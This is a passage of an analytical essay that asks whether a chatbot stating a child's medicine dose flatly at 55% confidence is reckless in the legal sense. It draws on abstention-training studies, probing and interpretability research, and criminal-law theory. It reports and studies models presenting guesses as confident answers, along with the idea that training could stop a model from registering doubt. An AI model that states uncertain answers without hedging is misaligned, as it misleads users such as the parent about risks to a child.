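Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version published in *Nature*. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and thresholds equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. They also tested a simple remedy in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict. When the question didn't mention the marking scheme, the remedy reduced both errors and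 accuracy, so a developer interested in accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the scheme, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty.

Without the remedy, the models abstained more often as the stakes rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Stating the penalty for an error evidently makes models abstain more, but it doesn't ensure that they stop taking bad risks.

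Wei Xing raises a commercial objection in an essay that Live Science published as *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. He argues that users want confident answers to everything and that estimating uncertainty takes more computation than guessing. This may well explain why guessing persists, but it is a weak justification for a risky answer, because the child doesn't benefit when a company keeps its users. Adding a caveat also meets part of the objection, since the parent is still told a dose.

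The scheme is also limited because it sorts responses only into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores the size of an error and the many ways of hedging. An answer that gives a slightly excessive dose would lose as many points as one that gives ten times the right dose. They chose thresholds that markers can apply objectively because the actual harm from an error varies with the user and the situation.

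Proving that guessing maximises a score also does not show that a model learned to guess for that reason. Training experiments come closer to testing that causal claim.

### Training with penalties for wrong answers

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The first copy received 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second also had to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, and its score was reduced by the square of the difference between that number and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the second copy's answer has a 55% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.10 for claiming certainty and about 0.30 for reporting 55%.

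Both copies trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. The researchers had removed at least one necessary paragraph from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked facts it needed. After training, the first copy answered 63.0% of questions correctly and the second 62.1%. But the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 for the first copy and 0.03 for the second. The first copy's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

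On six other datasets, accuracy-only training widened the gap from 0.40 to 0.46, while the reward for honest confidence narrowed it to 0.21. On HotpotQA itself, the copy trained only for accuracy had narrowed its gap from 0.53 to 0.37, as it got more answers right. These results support the claim that rewarding accuracy alone can make a model more overconfident, at least on questions unlike those it trained on. Telling that copy to analyse its uncertainty helped little, reducing its HotpotQA gap only to 0.34. Damani and colleagues note that the error on unfamiliar questions is still large even with the reward for honest confidence, and that the model sometimes gives high confidence to contradictory answers.

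When a model reports its confidence as a number, someone else must still decide whether the answer is good enough to use. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained models to make that decision themselves, with a threshold *t* in the prompt and penalties based on *t*/(1 − *t*). Other researchers had tried this and found that the model behaved much the same whatever the threshold.

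He and colleagues attribute the failure to a common training step that rescales the rewards for a group of attempts at the same question. If the attempts have only two kinds of outcome, such as wrong answers and abstentions, the rescaling cancels out the size of the penalty, so a 9-point penalty for an error has the same effect on the model as a 1-point penalty. They removed that step and shrank all the rewards at high thresholds by the same factor, which kept training stable without changing when an answer is worth giving.

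Across eight benchmarks, a model with 4 billion parameters abstained on about 19% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and about 49% at 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model clearly responded to the stakes, though 81% is still short of the 90% requested.

The results were much worse for obscure facts. On a version of SimpleQA, accuracy fell short of the requested level by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 1 point on HotpotQA. Holding back matters most on questions about obscure facts, because the model may not have the fact at all.

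The reward for abstaining also has to be the right size. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without badly harming performance, particularly in larger models. But *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of attempts contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining scores better than answering in those groups, so the model may stop answering before it has learned what it can get right.

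*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) instead makes the reward depend on the question. A search agent that abstains receives a reward equal to its estimated chance of being wrong. Before a further adjustment for how often the agent abstains overall, answering therefore has the higher expected reward whenever the agent is more than 50% likely to be right, however serious the harm from an error. An agent trained this way would have reason to state the 55% dose. A threshold suited to the child's case has to account for the harm, either in the reward or, as *I-CALM* (2026) proposes for models already in use, in a prompt that states the reward for each outcome.

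### Unjustified or grossly unjustified

The formula identifies answers that aren't worth the risk, but the Code also requires a gross deviation. With a threshold of 0.75, a dose stated without hedging that has a 74% chance of being right has an expected score of −0.04. That answer is unjustified by a small margin, and few people would call it reckless.

In *Retributivism Refined*, Simons discusses a theory of criminal law that judges risks purely by balancing the interests on each side. He says an unfriendly critic could accuse it of extending criminal liability to any unjustified risk, however small. The Code avoids this criticism by requiring a gross deviation, but nobody can calculate that standard. Similarly, Ashton says that programming an algorithm not to be reckless is in many ways harder than programming it not to intend harm, because the standard for acceptable risk comes from outside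 the system and may change.

Under the Code, the deviation depends on the circumstances known to the person who acts. A pharmacology student could ask for the same dose just to check an answer, with nobody about to take it, and a chatbot often can't tell which kind of user it has. Here, though, the parent mentioned a feverish four-year-old, so the stakes were clear from the question.

How much the adviser loses by leaving out the caveat may be a better guide to whether the omission is gross than how far he falls below the threshold. Using the figures in the table, at 90% confidence the flat dose scores 0.60 and the dose with a caveat scores 0.69, so the omission is a small lapse. At 55%, it loses about 1.1 points, more than a correct answer is worth, and one more sentence would have avoided that loss. That looks like a gross deviation if the harm figure is anywhere near right. The omission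 stops being gross somewhere between 55% and 90%, and a jury would have to decide where.

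## Whether a machine can be reckless

A human adviser who is 55% sure of a child's dose and states it without a caveat probably fits the Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness. Reaching the same result for the chatbot takes an argument about what happens inside it:

1. A speaker is reckless if he is aware that his statement may well be false and disregards that risk, in gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave.
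2. Awareness of a risk requires only a state that represents the risk and is available when the speaker chooses what to say.
3. Some language models have such a state.
4. They sometimes disregard it, by answering flatly when they could have hedged.
5. At least some of those answers are gross deviations.

If all five premises hold, some language models are sometimes reckless, in the sense that they meet the definition. This does not settle whether anyone should blame or punish a model.

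### Whether recklessness needs awareness

The Code and *R v G* both require awareness, but the legal philosopher Antony Duff has argued that a person can be reckless without it. For Duff, a reckless person accepts a risk as worth taking, and failing to notice the risk can itself show that acceptance. If someone attacks another person so violently that death is an obvious risk, yet never thinks of death, Duff takes the oversight to show how little the victim's life counts in the attacker's reasoning. If Duff is right, a chatbot could be reckless about the dose without any internal doubt, simply because its training had left it giving little weight to accuracy.

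But accepting a risk is a response to it, and nobody can respond to a risk he hasn't noticed. The attacker's oversight may show that he cares too little about other people's lives in general, but not that he considered this death and accepted it. A chatbot's habit of sounding sure is likewise a general fault, and the habit alone doesn't mean that the chatbot disregarded a doubt about this dose.

There is also a good reason to treat ignoring a known risk as worse than failing to notice one. A man burning garden rubbish who sees sparks blowing towards his neighbour's fence could put the fire out at once, but if he hasn't looked up, he would have to do that first. On this account, awareness matters because it brings a person one step closer to doing the right thing, so failing to do it counts more heavily against them.

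### Function and experience

Premise 2 defines awareness by what a state does and leaves aside whether it feels like anything. Ashton takes the same approach to intent. He assumes that intent doesn't require a human brain, that other intelligent animals arguably have it, and that an artificial system plausibly could. He builds his definitions from legal authorities instead of psychology, partly because he thinks this gives programmers better protection from legal action.

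According to the authorities Ashton collects, a system directly intends an outcome if it decides to act and the outcome is the aim of the act. It obliquely intends a side effect if it knows that the side effect would ordinarily follow from achieving its aim. Ashton expects machine wrongdoing to be more likely to arise from side effects, because a system pursuing a single goal may adopt careless policies that a person would reject. The wrong dose meets neither definition, because it wasn't the chatbot's aim and, at 55% confidence, was far from certain to follow. That leaves the lower levels of fault, which Ashton includes partly because courts may decide that algorithms are incapable of the higher ones.

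In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the law professors Abbott and Sarch offer a test of knowledge that extends to recklessness. A system knows a fact if it has enough of the dispositions that go with knowing it: it says yes when asked if the fact is true, revises its plans on learning otherwise, and behaves as though the fact were true. For recklessness, the fact it must know is that a substantial risk exists. One could therefore ask the chatbot whether it is sure of the dose, or give it a search tool and see whether it looks up the doses it is unsure of more often than the ones it knows. A chatbot might well pass some of these checks and fail others, and Abbott and Sarch, who present the test as a sketch, don't say how many dispositions are enough.

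The opposing view is that awareness requires conscious experience. A smoke alarm responds to smoke, but it isn't aware of a fire. The Code's own phrase is "consciously disregards". In a book that Simons reviewed, Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan argue that criminal liability should always require conscious awareness of risk.

In criminal law, "conscious" usually means that the person noticed the risk rather than overlooked or forgot it. Philosophers of mind also use the word for felt experience. Lawyers have seldom needed to separate the two meanings, because every defendant who noticed a risk also had experiences. A chatbot might have the equivalent of noticing without any experience, and the drafters of the Code had no reason to consider such a case.

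Even people can be aware of something without thinking about it. A cook who is busy talking picks up a cloth before she takes a pan out of the oven. She may not think about the heat at all, but she is aware of it in the sense that the information guides her hands. If she then handed the pan to a child without warning, she could hardly claim to have been unaware that it was hot.

If awareness of a risk matters because it brings a person one step closer to acting well, a usable representation of the risk brings a machine equally close, whether or not it feels anything. One could object that the cook's unspoken awareness counts only because she is a conscious being who could call it to mind, and that the same arrangement in a thing that experiences nothing would be mere mechanism. This may be right about the word "aware", but it doesn't explain what experience would add to the reason for caring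 about awareness. Experience seems more likely to matter to whether the machine deserves resentment. The functional reading is better for deciding whether the definition fits, though a court that read "consciously" literally could disagree.

### Opaque recklessness

Criminal lawyers also disagree about half-formed awareness. Ferzan's *Opaque Recklessness* (2001) concerns people who know that they are doing something dangerous but don't think through what makes it so. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend might think "this is stupid" without picturing an oncoming car. If recklessness about a death requires awareness of the risk of death, he may not count as reckless, even though he deliberately did something he knew was dangerous. Ferzan also warns of the opposite error, where the law treats such people as if they had been fully aware.

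One repair Ferzan considers is to say that a driver who foresaw "harm" thereby foresaw death, but a person can think of harm without thinking of death. Another is to look for an earlier choice not to think about the danger, but it is doubtful that people can will themselves not to notice something, and the earlier choice might be just as opaque. Ferzan instead proposes adding a new mental state to the Code, one that combines a conscious decision to do something dangerous with a "preconscious appreciation" of the exact risk. The driver in some sense grasps the risk without having spelled it out to himself.

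A language model could be in a similar position. It might have a general signal that an answer is unreliable, but no representation of a four-year-old falling ill. How much this matters depends on which wrong is being considered. For the wrong of making a false statement, the relevant risk is only that the statement is untrue, and a signal that tracks the chance of error in this answer comes very close to representing that risk. But the signal doesn't represent the risk of injuring a child. The chatbot could therefore be reckless about whether the dose it gives is correct and, at most, opaquely reckless about the harm.

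### Three degrees of registered uncertainty

"Registered uncertainty" means an internal state of the model that varies with how likely its answer is to be wrong. Such a state can play a smaller or larger part in what the model does:

- The model *carries* its uncertainty if a probe can read it from the activations, even if it has no effect on anything the model writes.
- The model *uses* its uncertainty if the state affects how it answers, so that changing the state would change which dose it names, how it words the answer, or whether it answers at all.
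- The model can *report* its uncertainty if it can put the doubt into words, either when someone asks or in its reasoning trace, the text it writes for itself before answering.

| View of awareness | What the view needs | What would show it in the dose case |
|---|---|---|
| Expansive notion of knowing in the Google DeepMind taxonomy | Carried | A probe detects that the dose is a guess |
| Functional reading in premise 2 | Used | The doubt can make the model hedge, abstain or pick another dose |
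| Dispositional test | Used, and usually reportable | The model also admits the doubt if the parent asks |
| Opaque recklessness | Used, with the exact risk within reach | The model treats the answer as risky and can say why when prompted |
| Conscious awareness, meaning that the risk was in mind | Reported before the answer | The reasoning trace says that the dose is a guess |
| Conscious awareness, meaning felt experience | More than any of the three | Nobody has an agreed test |

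A machine needs more than an internal doubt to be reckless. A person's blood may contain signs of an illness he doesn't know about. The information is inside him, but he can't act on it, so he doesn't disregard it when he drives to work. Likewise, a machine doesn't disregard a doubt that only an outside researcher can extract.

A sensible requirement for recklessness is that the model's doubt can affect answers of this kind, which we can check by looking at other occasions. Requiring the doubt to affect the wording of the particular answer would mean that no flat answer could ever be reckless, since a reckless person is someone whose awareness of a risk fails to change what they do. He and colleagues trained a model to respond to stated thresholds, and as the threshold rose, it held back more often and was more accurate on the questions it still answered. Holding back at random wouldn't have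 improved its accuracy, so something that tracked its errors must have been affecting the choice. If such a model later gives the parent a flat guess because the prompt mentions no threshold, it looks like a speaker who had a doubt they could have used but didn't act on it.

A model's ability to report a doubt is good evidence that it can use the doubt, but it seems wrong to require that ability. Models can learn to say "I'm not certain" as a polite formula, and people often act on things they couldn't put into words. Requiring it would also favour systems that are hard to interpret. Abbott and Sarch illustrate the problem with two self-driving cars that run down pedestrians. The code of the first can be reconstructed as a rule to hit anyone who makes a rude gesture, while the second has learned to do the same in a way nobody can explain. They find it hard to see why only the first car should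 count as culpable.

### Whether the state exists

Some artificial systems don't satisfy premise 3. Ashton notes that model-free reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which moves work well without predicting what they lead to, has reached a superhuman level in several games. Such a system has no estimate of a risk, so it can't disregard one. Base language models are well calibrated on short answers, which suggests that language models may have a suitable state. But calibration alone doesn't show that a model uses that state, and only experiments on particular models can settle whether it does.

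Ashton quotes the trial judge in *R v Moloney*, an English murder case, who reminded the jury that they couldn't take off the top of a man's head and look at his intent. Researchers can do something like this with an algorithm, so its estimates are, in principle, observable. They have begun to try it with people too. *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain*, by Jones, Montague and Yaffe, describes a brain-imaging experiment designed to detect differences between mental states that matter in criminal law, such as knowing that someone will die and being aware of a substantial risk of it.

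Ashton also sees a danger in examining an algorithm's internal states to judge intent. An algorithm with a badly wrong estimate of the likelihood of harm wouldn't count as intending the harm, and he thinks algorithms could conceivably exploit this. The same loophole exists for recklessness. If a developer trained a chatbot not to register doubt, without making its answers any better, the chatbot could never be reckless. In *St. Amant*, the Supreme Court accepted a similar "premium on ignorance" to avoid deterring people from criticising officials. It is hard to think of a comparable reason for accepting it in a source of information about medical doses.

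### What counts as disregarding a doubt

The easy part of premise 4 is that the chatbot could have hedged. Language models often write "I think" and "check the label." An opening "I think" requires the doubt to be present before the model writes the number, but the model can also add a caveat afterward, which would help the parent just as much.

The hard part is defining disregard. In common-law systems such as those of England and the United States, it means little more than going ahead despite a known risk. A driver who sees the risk of overtaking on a blind bend and takes it without good reason is reckless, whether he doesn't care about other drivers or is sure the road will be clear.

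German law puts those two drivers into different categories. *Dolus eventualis*, the weakest form of intent, applies to someone who recognises that harm may result and accepts it. Conscious negligence applies to someone who recognises the same possibility but trusts that it won't happen. The classification can determine the outcome of a case, because many offences require intent. Scholars agree that dolus eventualis requires awareness that harm may follow, but they dispute whether it also requires an attitude such as approval.

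A person can accept a result without wanting it. In a well-known 1955 case, two men planned to rob an acquaintance. They first thought of throttling him with a leather belt, saw that this might kill him, and decided to knock him out with a sandbag instead. The sandbag burst, so they used the belt after all, and he died. Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld their murder convictions. They would have much preferred him to live, but the court held that they had accepted his death by using a method they had earlier rejected as too dangerous.

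It is hard to say which category fits the chatbot. Under an old test from the German jurist Reinhard Frank, a person accepts a bad result if he would have acted the same way had he been certain of it. If the chatbot's internal state had marked this dose as certainly wrong, it would presumably have named another, so by Frank's test it didn't accept the error. But it might well have named the other dose just as flatly, sounding equally sure whatever its doubt. By this test, the wrong dose is therefore conscious negligence at most, while the overstated confidence is something closer to acceptance.

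Models may also have a rough counterpart to trusting that all will be well. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models had more confidence in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's suggestion. If a model's estimate of its own accuracy rises once it has committed to a dose, it behaves a little like the driver who tells himself that the road is bound to be clear. This is only an analogy, because the experiment compared two ways of presenting an answer and didn't measure whether a model's doubt faded over time.

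So premise 4 is reasonably secure if disregard means going ahead despite a usable doubt. If disregard means accepting the possible error, the premise needs evidence of an attitude towards the risk, and it isn't clear what would count as such evidence in a network. The common-law test requires only the first kind of disregard, so it is easier for a machine to meet.

### Which part of the system is the speaker

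Suppose researchers find the doubt represented in the middle layers of the network, but the later layers, which produce the sentence, don't use it. One might object that no single thing both knew of the risk and ignored it, because the layers that registered the doubt did not produce the sentence. Courts meet a similar difficulty with companies, where one employee may have the information and another may sign the statement.

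In brains too, the regions that store a person's memories are not the ones that move his lips, yet nobody concludes that he never lies. We treat him as a single speaker because what he remembers can ordinarily affect what he says. This suggests a test for the network. If the doubt affects the wording under some prompts, the two parts belong to one speaker, and the flat answer counts as that speaker disregarding its doubt. If nothing can make the doubt affect the wording or any other choice the model makes, the doubt is present in the model but is not the usable state that premise 3 requires.

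Random sampling raises a further difficulty, because the chatbot will sometimes give a dose that has a 5% chance of being right, and it would be odd to say that the model chose that dose over the others. But a doctor who rolled a die to pick a dose would be reckless for using the die and then stating the result as though he had looked it up. Likewise, the chatbot's fault would lie in a policy of answering in the same firm tone whichever dose is drawn. This means treating the model and its sampling software together as the speaker.

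In some products, one program writes the answer and another scores it for likely error. A company might ignore the score when it sends the answer to the user. The model that wrote the answer may then have had no doubt to disregard, and any recklessness would belong to whoever connected the two programs in that way.

### Setting a standard and condemning a breach

Premise 5 applies the standard of a law-abiding person to a machine. Ashton notes that the "reasonable person" may have to become a "reasonable algorithm". This could make the standard stricter in some respects, since a chatbot can add a caveat without effort, embarrassment or loss of time. But a standard based on what existing chatbots usually do would be far too lenient, because they commonly state guesses without a caveat.

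Premise 5 also combines two judgements. Robinson, in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, criticises laws modelled on the Code for not distinguishing the risks that criminal law prohibits from the circumstances in which a person's disregard of a risk deserves criminal liability. In his view, these laws define only those circumstances and never state a rule of conduct. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) explains that Germanic legal systems make a similar distinction in civil law, where wrongfulness depends objectively on whether the conduct was incorrect, while fault assigns blame for it.

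A rule of conduct for chatbots could, for instance, forbid them to state a child's dose without a caveat when their confidence is below some level. Anyone could check whether a chatbot had broken this rule, and by how much, without deciding whether a chatbot can deserve condemnation. Premise 5 can therefore be true of a machine if "gross deviation" means a large breach of such a rule. An argument about whether the definition fits should use only this meaning, because if the phrase meant a breach that deserves condemnation, premise 5 would presuppose what a sceptic denies.

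### Objections to the description

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, reject this approach because, in their view, current AI programs don't have intentions in the way that people do. If a language model invents a list of someone's crimes, they write, "it makes no sense to ask" whether it acted with actual malice, the standard of fault in *St. Amant*. They think the model should be compared to a defectively designed product, not a reckless journalist.

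They offer two replacements. The law could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Or it could apply an objective standard to the people who designed or deployed the program, rather than to the program itself. Their failure to take reasonable care would then be enough for liability, even where a human speaker would have to be reckless.

The claim that models lack intentions is a weaker objection to the five-premise argument than it seems. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and a person can be reckless without intending any harm. A system might lack intentions in the full human sense and still have a usable representation of its own doubt. Ayres and Balkin would have to show that models lack this representation too, but they argue mainly from the absence of intentions.

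Ayres and Balkin's stronger argument is about policy. The law requires proof of what a speaker actually thought because this protects human liberty and because a stricter rule would frighten people out of saying valuable things. A chatbot has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence. They consider the reply that listeners also have an interest in hearing what a chatbot produces, and answer that the law doesn't protect deliberate or reckless defamation of public figures just because listeners want to hear it. The argument doesn't depend on whether a model has a state that fits the definition of recklessness. It is a good reason to leave that question out of the law, but one can accept it and still think that some unhedged answers are reckless.

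Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Defamation Machine*, thinks the question of actual malice does make sense, but that it involves two problems, whether an AI can produce meaning and whether it can have knowledge. He says these are related but distinct. The problem of meaning may be a reason not to call a chatbot reckless, and the five premises don't mention it. If the sentence about the dose is just a string of characters, the chatbot has asserted nothing that it could be reckless about. One can reply that the parent reasonably takes the string as a statement, which is enough for it to mislead her, but it is less clear that this is enough to make the chatbot the one who asserted it.

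Grimmelmann adds that lawyers needn't accept whatever philosophers conclude. The legal system has always been willing to use artificial rules for artificial persons, and if corporations can be human enough to commit defamation, "so can computers". A court could therefore find a chatbot reckless by convention, but that wouldn't show that the chatbot was aware of anything.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) separates an AI system's legal status from governance and from how the law attributes conduct and intent. It proposes factors for deciding when to treat AI conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose, without granting the system rights or personhood. Similar factors for recklessness could include whether the model took its uncertainty into account on other occasions and how easily it could have hedged.

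### Blame and punishment

Abbott and Sarch define criminal culpability as behaviour that shows insufficient regard for legally protected interests. On this definition, the law could deem a system culpable if it can take human interests and legal requirements into account but acts without giving them proper weight. They call this legal culpability and take no position on moral blame, which may depend more on a person's private motives and feelings.

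Several familiar objections count against morally blaming a chatbot but not against describing it as reckless. A chatbot that feels nothing can't be ashamed of giving the wrong dose, and it may not be able to understand a reproach as more than text to respond to. It also didn't choose the training that produced its flat tone. These are reasons to doubt that resenting a chatbot makes sense, but they don't show that it had no usable doubt or that it couldn't have hedged.

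Other objections apply only to punishment. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy defends direct criminal liability for machines in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010). As Abbott and Sarch quote him, if an AI meets every external and internal element of an offence, "there is no reason to prevent" liability. Abbott and Sarch agree that there is a coherent case for this, but conclude that punishing AI isn't justified.

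They think punishing an AI could deter its developers, owners and users, and express condemnation on behalf of victims. But they say it could also give in to a popular demand for revenge, harm innocent people who own or rely on the system, and suggest that AI is an actor equal to humans, with a claim to rights. They argue that modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would achieve much the same benefits with fewer drawbacks.

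The Code also requires a voluntary act, which excludes reflexes and movements during sleep, and this is a further obstacle to conviction. Abbott and Sarch cite a philosophical account on which an act is voluntary only if conscious mental representations guide it. On that account, a system without conscious experience could not commit even an offence that requires no fault, unless legislators changed the requirement or made it an offence for the system to omit some precaution. The chatbot's lack of conscious experience is therefore a more serious obstacle to convicting it than to claiming that it disregarded a risk.

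Making the chatbot a legal person wouldn't remove the practical difficulty either. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes an article by Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for regulating AI agents. She writes that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such person behind it, but a chatbot sold by a company usually does, and a court that wanted to respond to the wrong dose could begin with that person.

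## Measuring whether a model registered its uncertainty

Even a model that can register doubt won't do so every time it gets something wrong. To call the chatbot reckless about the dose it gave the parent, someone would have to show four things about that one answer:

1. A signal of doubt existed before the model named the dose, or while it was writing the reply.
2. The signal tracked the chance of error in this answer, not just the difficulty of the topic.
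3. Changing the signal changes what the model says.
4. The model could have hedged.

The timing condition follows from the test in *SuperValu*, though a doubt that arises just after the model gives the number still comes early enough for it to add a caveat.

It matters whether a signal tracks errors in particular answers, because some signals are too general. If a student feels nervous in every chemistry exam, her nervousness gives her no particular reason to distrust her answer to question six. Likewise, a signal that rises whenever someone asks about medicine would be just as high when the model had the dose right as when it had it wrong.

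If changing a signal changes the dose, the signal has some influence. But the chatbot's fault was leaving out the caveat, so it is stronger evidence if changing the signal makes the model hedge or decline to answer. The model must also have been able to hedge. A model told to reply with a single digit has no room for a caveat, so its wrong digits aren't reckless.

### Probabilities and repeated answers

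The most obvious place to look for doubt is the probabilities the model computes as it writes. If the token for the dose had a probability of 0.55, there was a sign of uncertainty when the model wrote the number. In a longer reply, however, most tokens have little to do with whether the answer is right.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested several ways to address this problem on small open models. When Mistral-7b-instruct answered trivia questions, averaging its scores across all tokens in the reply gave a discrimination score of 0.60, where 0.50 is chance. Taking the lowest score among only the answer's tokens gave 0.75.

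Token probabilities can do better when each answer has only one possible wording. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave each SimpleQA question four numbered options, so that every answer was a single digit. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right, and the probability of its chosen digit had a discrimination score of 0.90. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model, the score was 0.62. Because a signal that works well in one model may be weak in another, we couldn't use evidence about GPT-4o to determine what happened in the parent's chatbot.

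Another approach is to compare repeated answers, as Nakkiran and colleagues did. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, drew ten answers to each question, grouped those that implied each other, and measured how widely the answers were spread over the groups. In its simplest form, the measure is

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If all ten replies to the parent named the same dose, *H* would be 0. If six named one dose and the other four each named a different one, it would be about 1.23, and ten different doses would give about 2.30.

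Semantic entropy averaged a discrimination score of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. A version that counted every wording as a different answer scored 0.691. A classifier trained on the model's final activations scored 0.687, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different source. The models are from the Llama 2 generation and are now old, but semantic entropy needs only a model's replies, so researchers can apply it to systems whose internals they can't see.

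Semantic entropy misses errors that a model makes consistently. If the chatbot had learned the wrong dose and gave it ten times out of ten, *H* would be 0. Semantic entropy also gives every answer to a question the same score, although a dose that appears in 55% of replies is a much better guess than one that appears in 5%. The share of replies that agree with the dose the chatbot gave tracks the risk in that answer more closely.

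Even so, the extra replies come from conversations that the parent never had. They show how the model tends to answer, but not whether anything in the original conversation registered the disagreement. Results can vary without any internal record of uncertainty, as they do when someone tosses a coin. Nakkiran and colleagues found that add-ons could predict the spread of answers from the question alone, which suggests that some models carry a trace of the disagreement before they answer. Finding that trace in a particular conversation requires examining the model's internals.

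### Reading doubt from activations

To build a probe, researchers ask a model many questions, mark its answers, and record its activations at one token of each reply. Each recording is a list of several thousand numbers. The researchers choose a weight for each position in the list so that the weighted sum separates right answers from wrong ones. If the probe also works on new questions, the activations contain information about error.

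Kadavath and colleagues used probes in this way in 2022. They also found that models were fairly well calibrated when asked whether their own answers were true. Orgad and colleagues compared both methods on ten datasets and refined the probing by reading the activations at the exact words of the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives discrimination scores for Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia, on working out whom a pronoun refers to, and on mathematics.

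| Method | Trivia | Pronouns | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score within the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probe at the end of the question is good evidence on timing because it reads the model before the reply begins. But it gives the same reading whatever the model goes on to say. Orgad and colleagues take that reading to reflect the model's general ability to answer the question, which is close to a measure of difficulty. The signal fades as the reply begins, then peaks at the answer. A reading taken at the answer can differ between a right dose and a wrong one, so it is better evidence that the model tracks whether its answer is correct. The model can also still add a caveat at that point.

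Orgad and colleagues found that their probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts, and did no better than token probabilities on other tasks. An investigator would therefore need to test a probe on questions about medicines before relying on its result about the dose. In some cases, the researchers could also identify the correct answer from the model's activations while the model kept giving a wrong one, which is closer to knowledge than to recklessness.

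Other researchers have looked for signs that a model recognises the subject of a question. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues split activations into many separate features and found some that respond to familiar names and others that respond to unfamiliar ones. Strengthening these features could make a chat model decline questions about familiar names or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) described something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar names suppress a default tendency to decline.

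These features influence what a model says, but they are weak evidence of tracking. The parent probably asked about a common medicine with a familiar name. A model could recognise the name without having learned the dose for a four-year-old, so the feature would not indicate uncertainty about the dose.

### Information that a model doesn't use

The main objection to probes is that they may decode information that the model never uses. Researchers fit a probe's weights using an answer key, which the model doesn't have when it answers. With thousands of numbers to choose from, they may find a combination that predicts errors but doesn't affect any later layer of the network.

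Experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that this is a serious worry. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measure how small changes in the activations affect the words the model writes then or later, and average the effects over a thousand prompts. The lens can then be applied to new activations to list the words they dispose the model to say. The researchers can also replace one word's representation with another's and see what changes. When the prompt was about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider", though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

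In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped its representation of "Spanish" for that of "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and when asked for a famous author in that language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, but the swap affected only some of them.

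The same could be true of doubt. A representation of "unsure" might be present whenever the chatbot guesses, and might shape its reply when a user asks how sure it is, without affecting how it states a dose. Testing this would require changing the representation while the chatbot is stating doses.

Gurnee and colleagues also split the representations of concepts into a part that the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part typically accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation in the representation, but swapping it for another concept's readable part put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5%. A probe can use the whole representation, so it might draw mostly on the remainder, which has little effect on what the model reports.

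None of these experiments tested doubt about facts, and finding nothing with the lens wouldn't show that the model had no doubt. For example, when the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, though no character count appeared in the lens. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the method favours "coherent" features, roughly those whose effects grow in a consistent way as the computation proceeds, so it could miss doubt that takes some other form. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the lens finds something significant but warns that it is easy to read too much into explanations made after seeing the results.

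### Changing a model's confidence

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models use their confidence when deciding whether to answer. They first gave each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to decline, and recorded its confidence. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to decline, and told the model to choose it if no answer was clearly correct.

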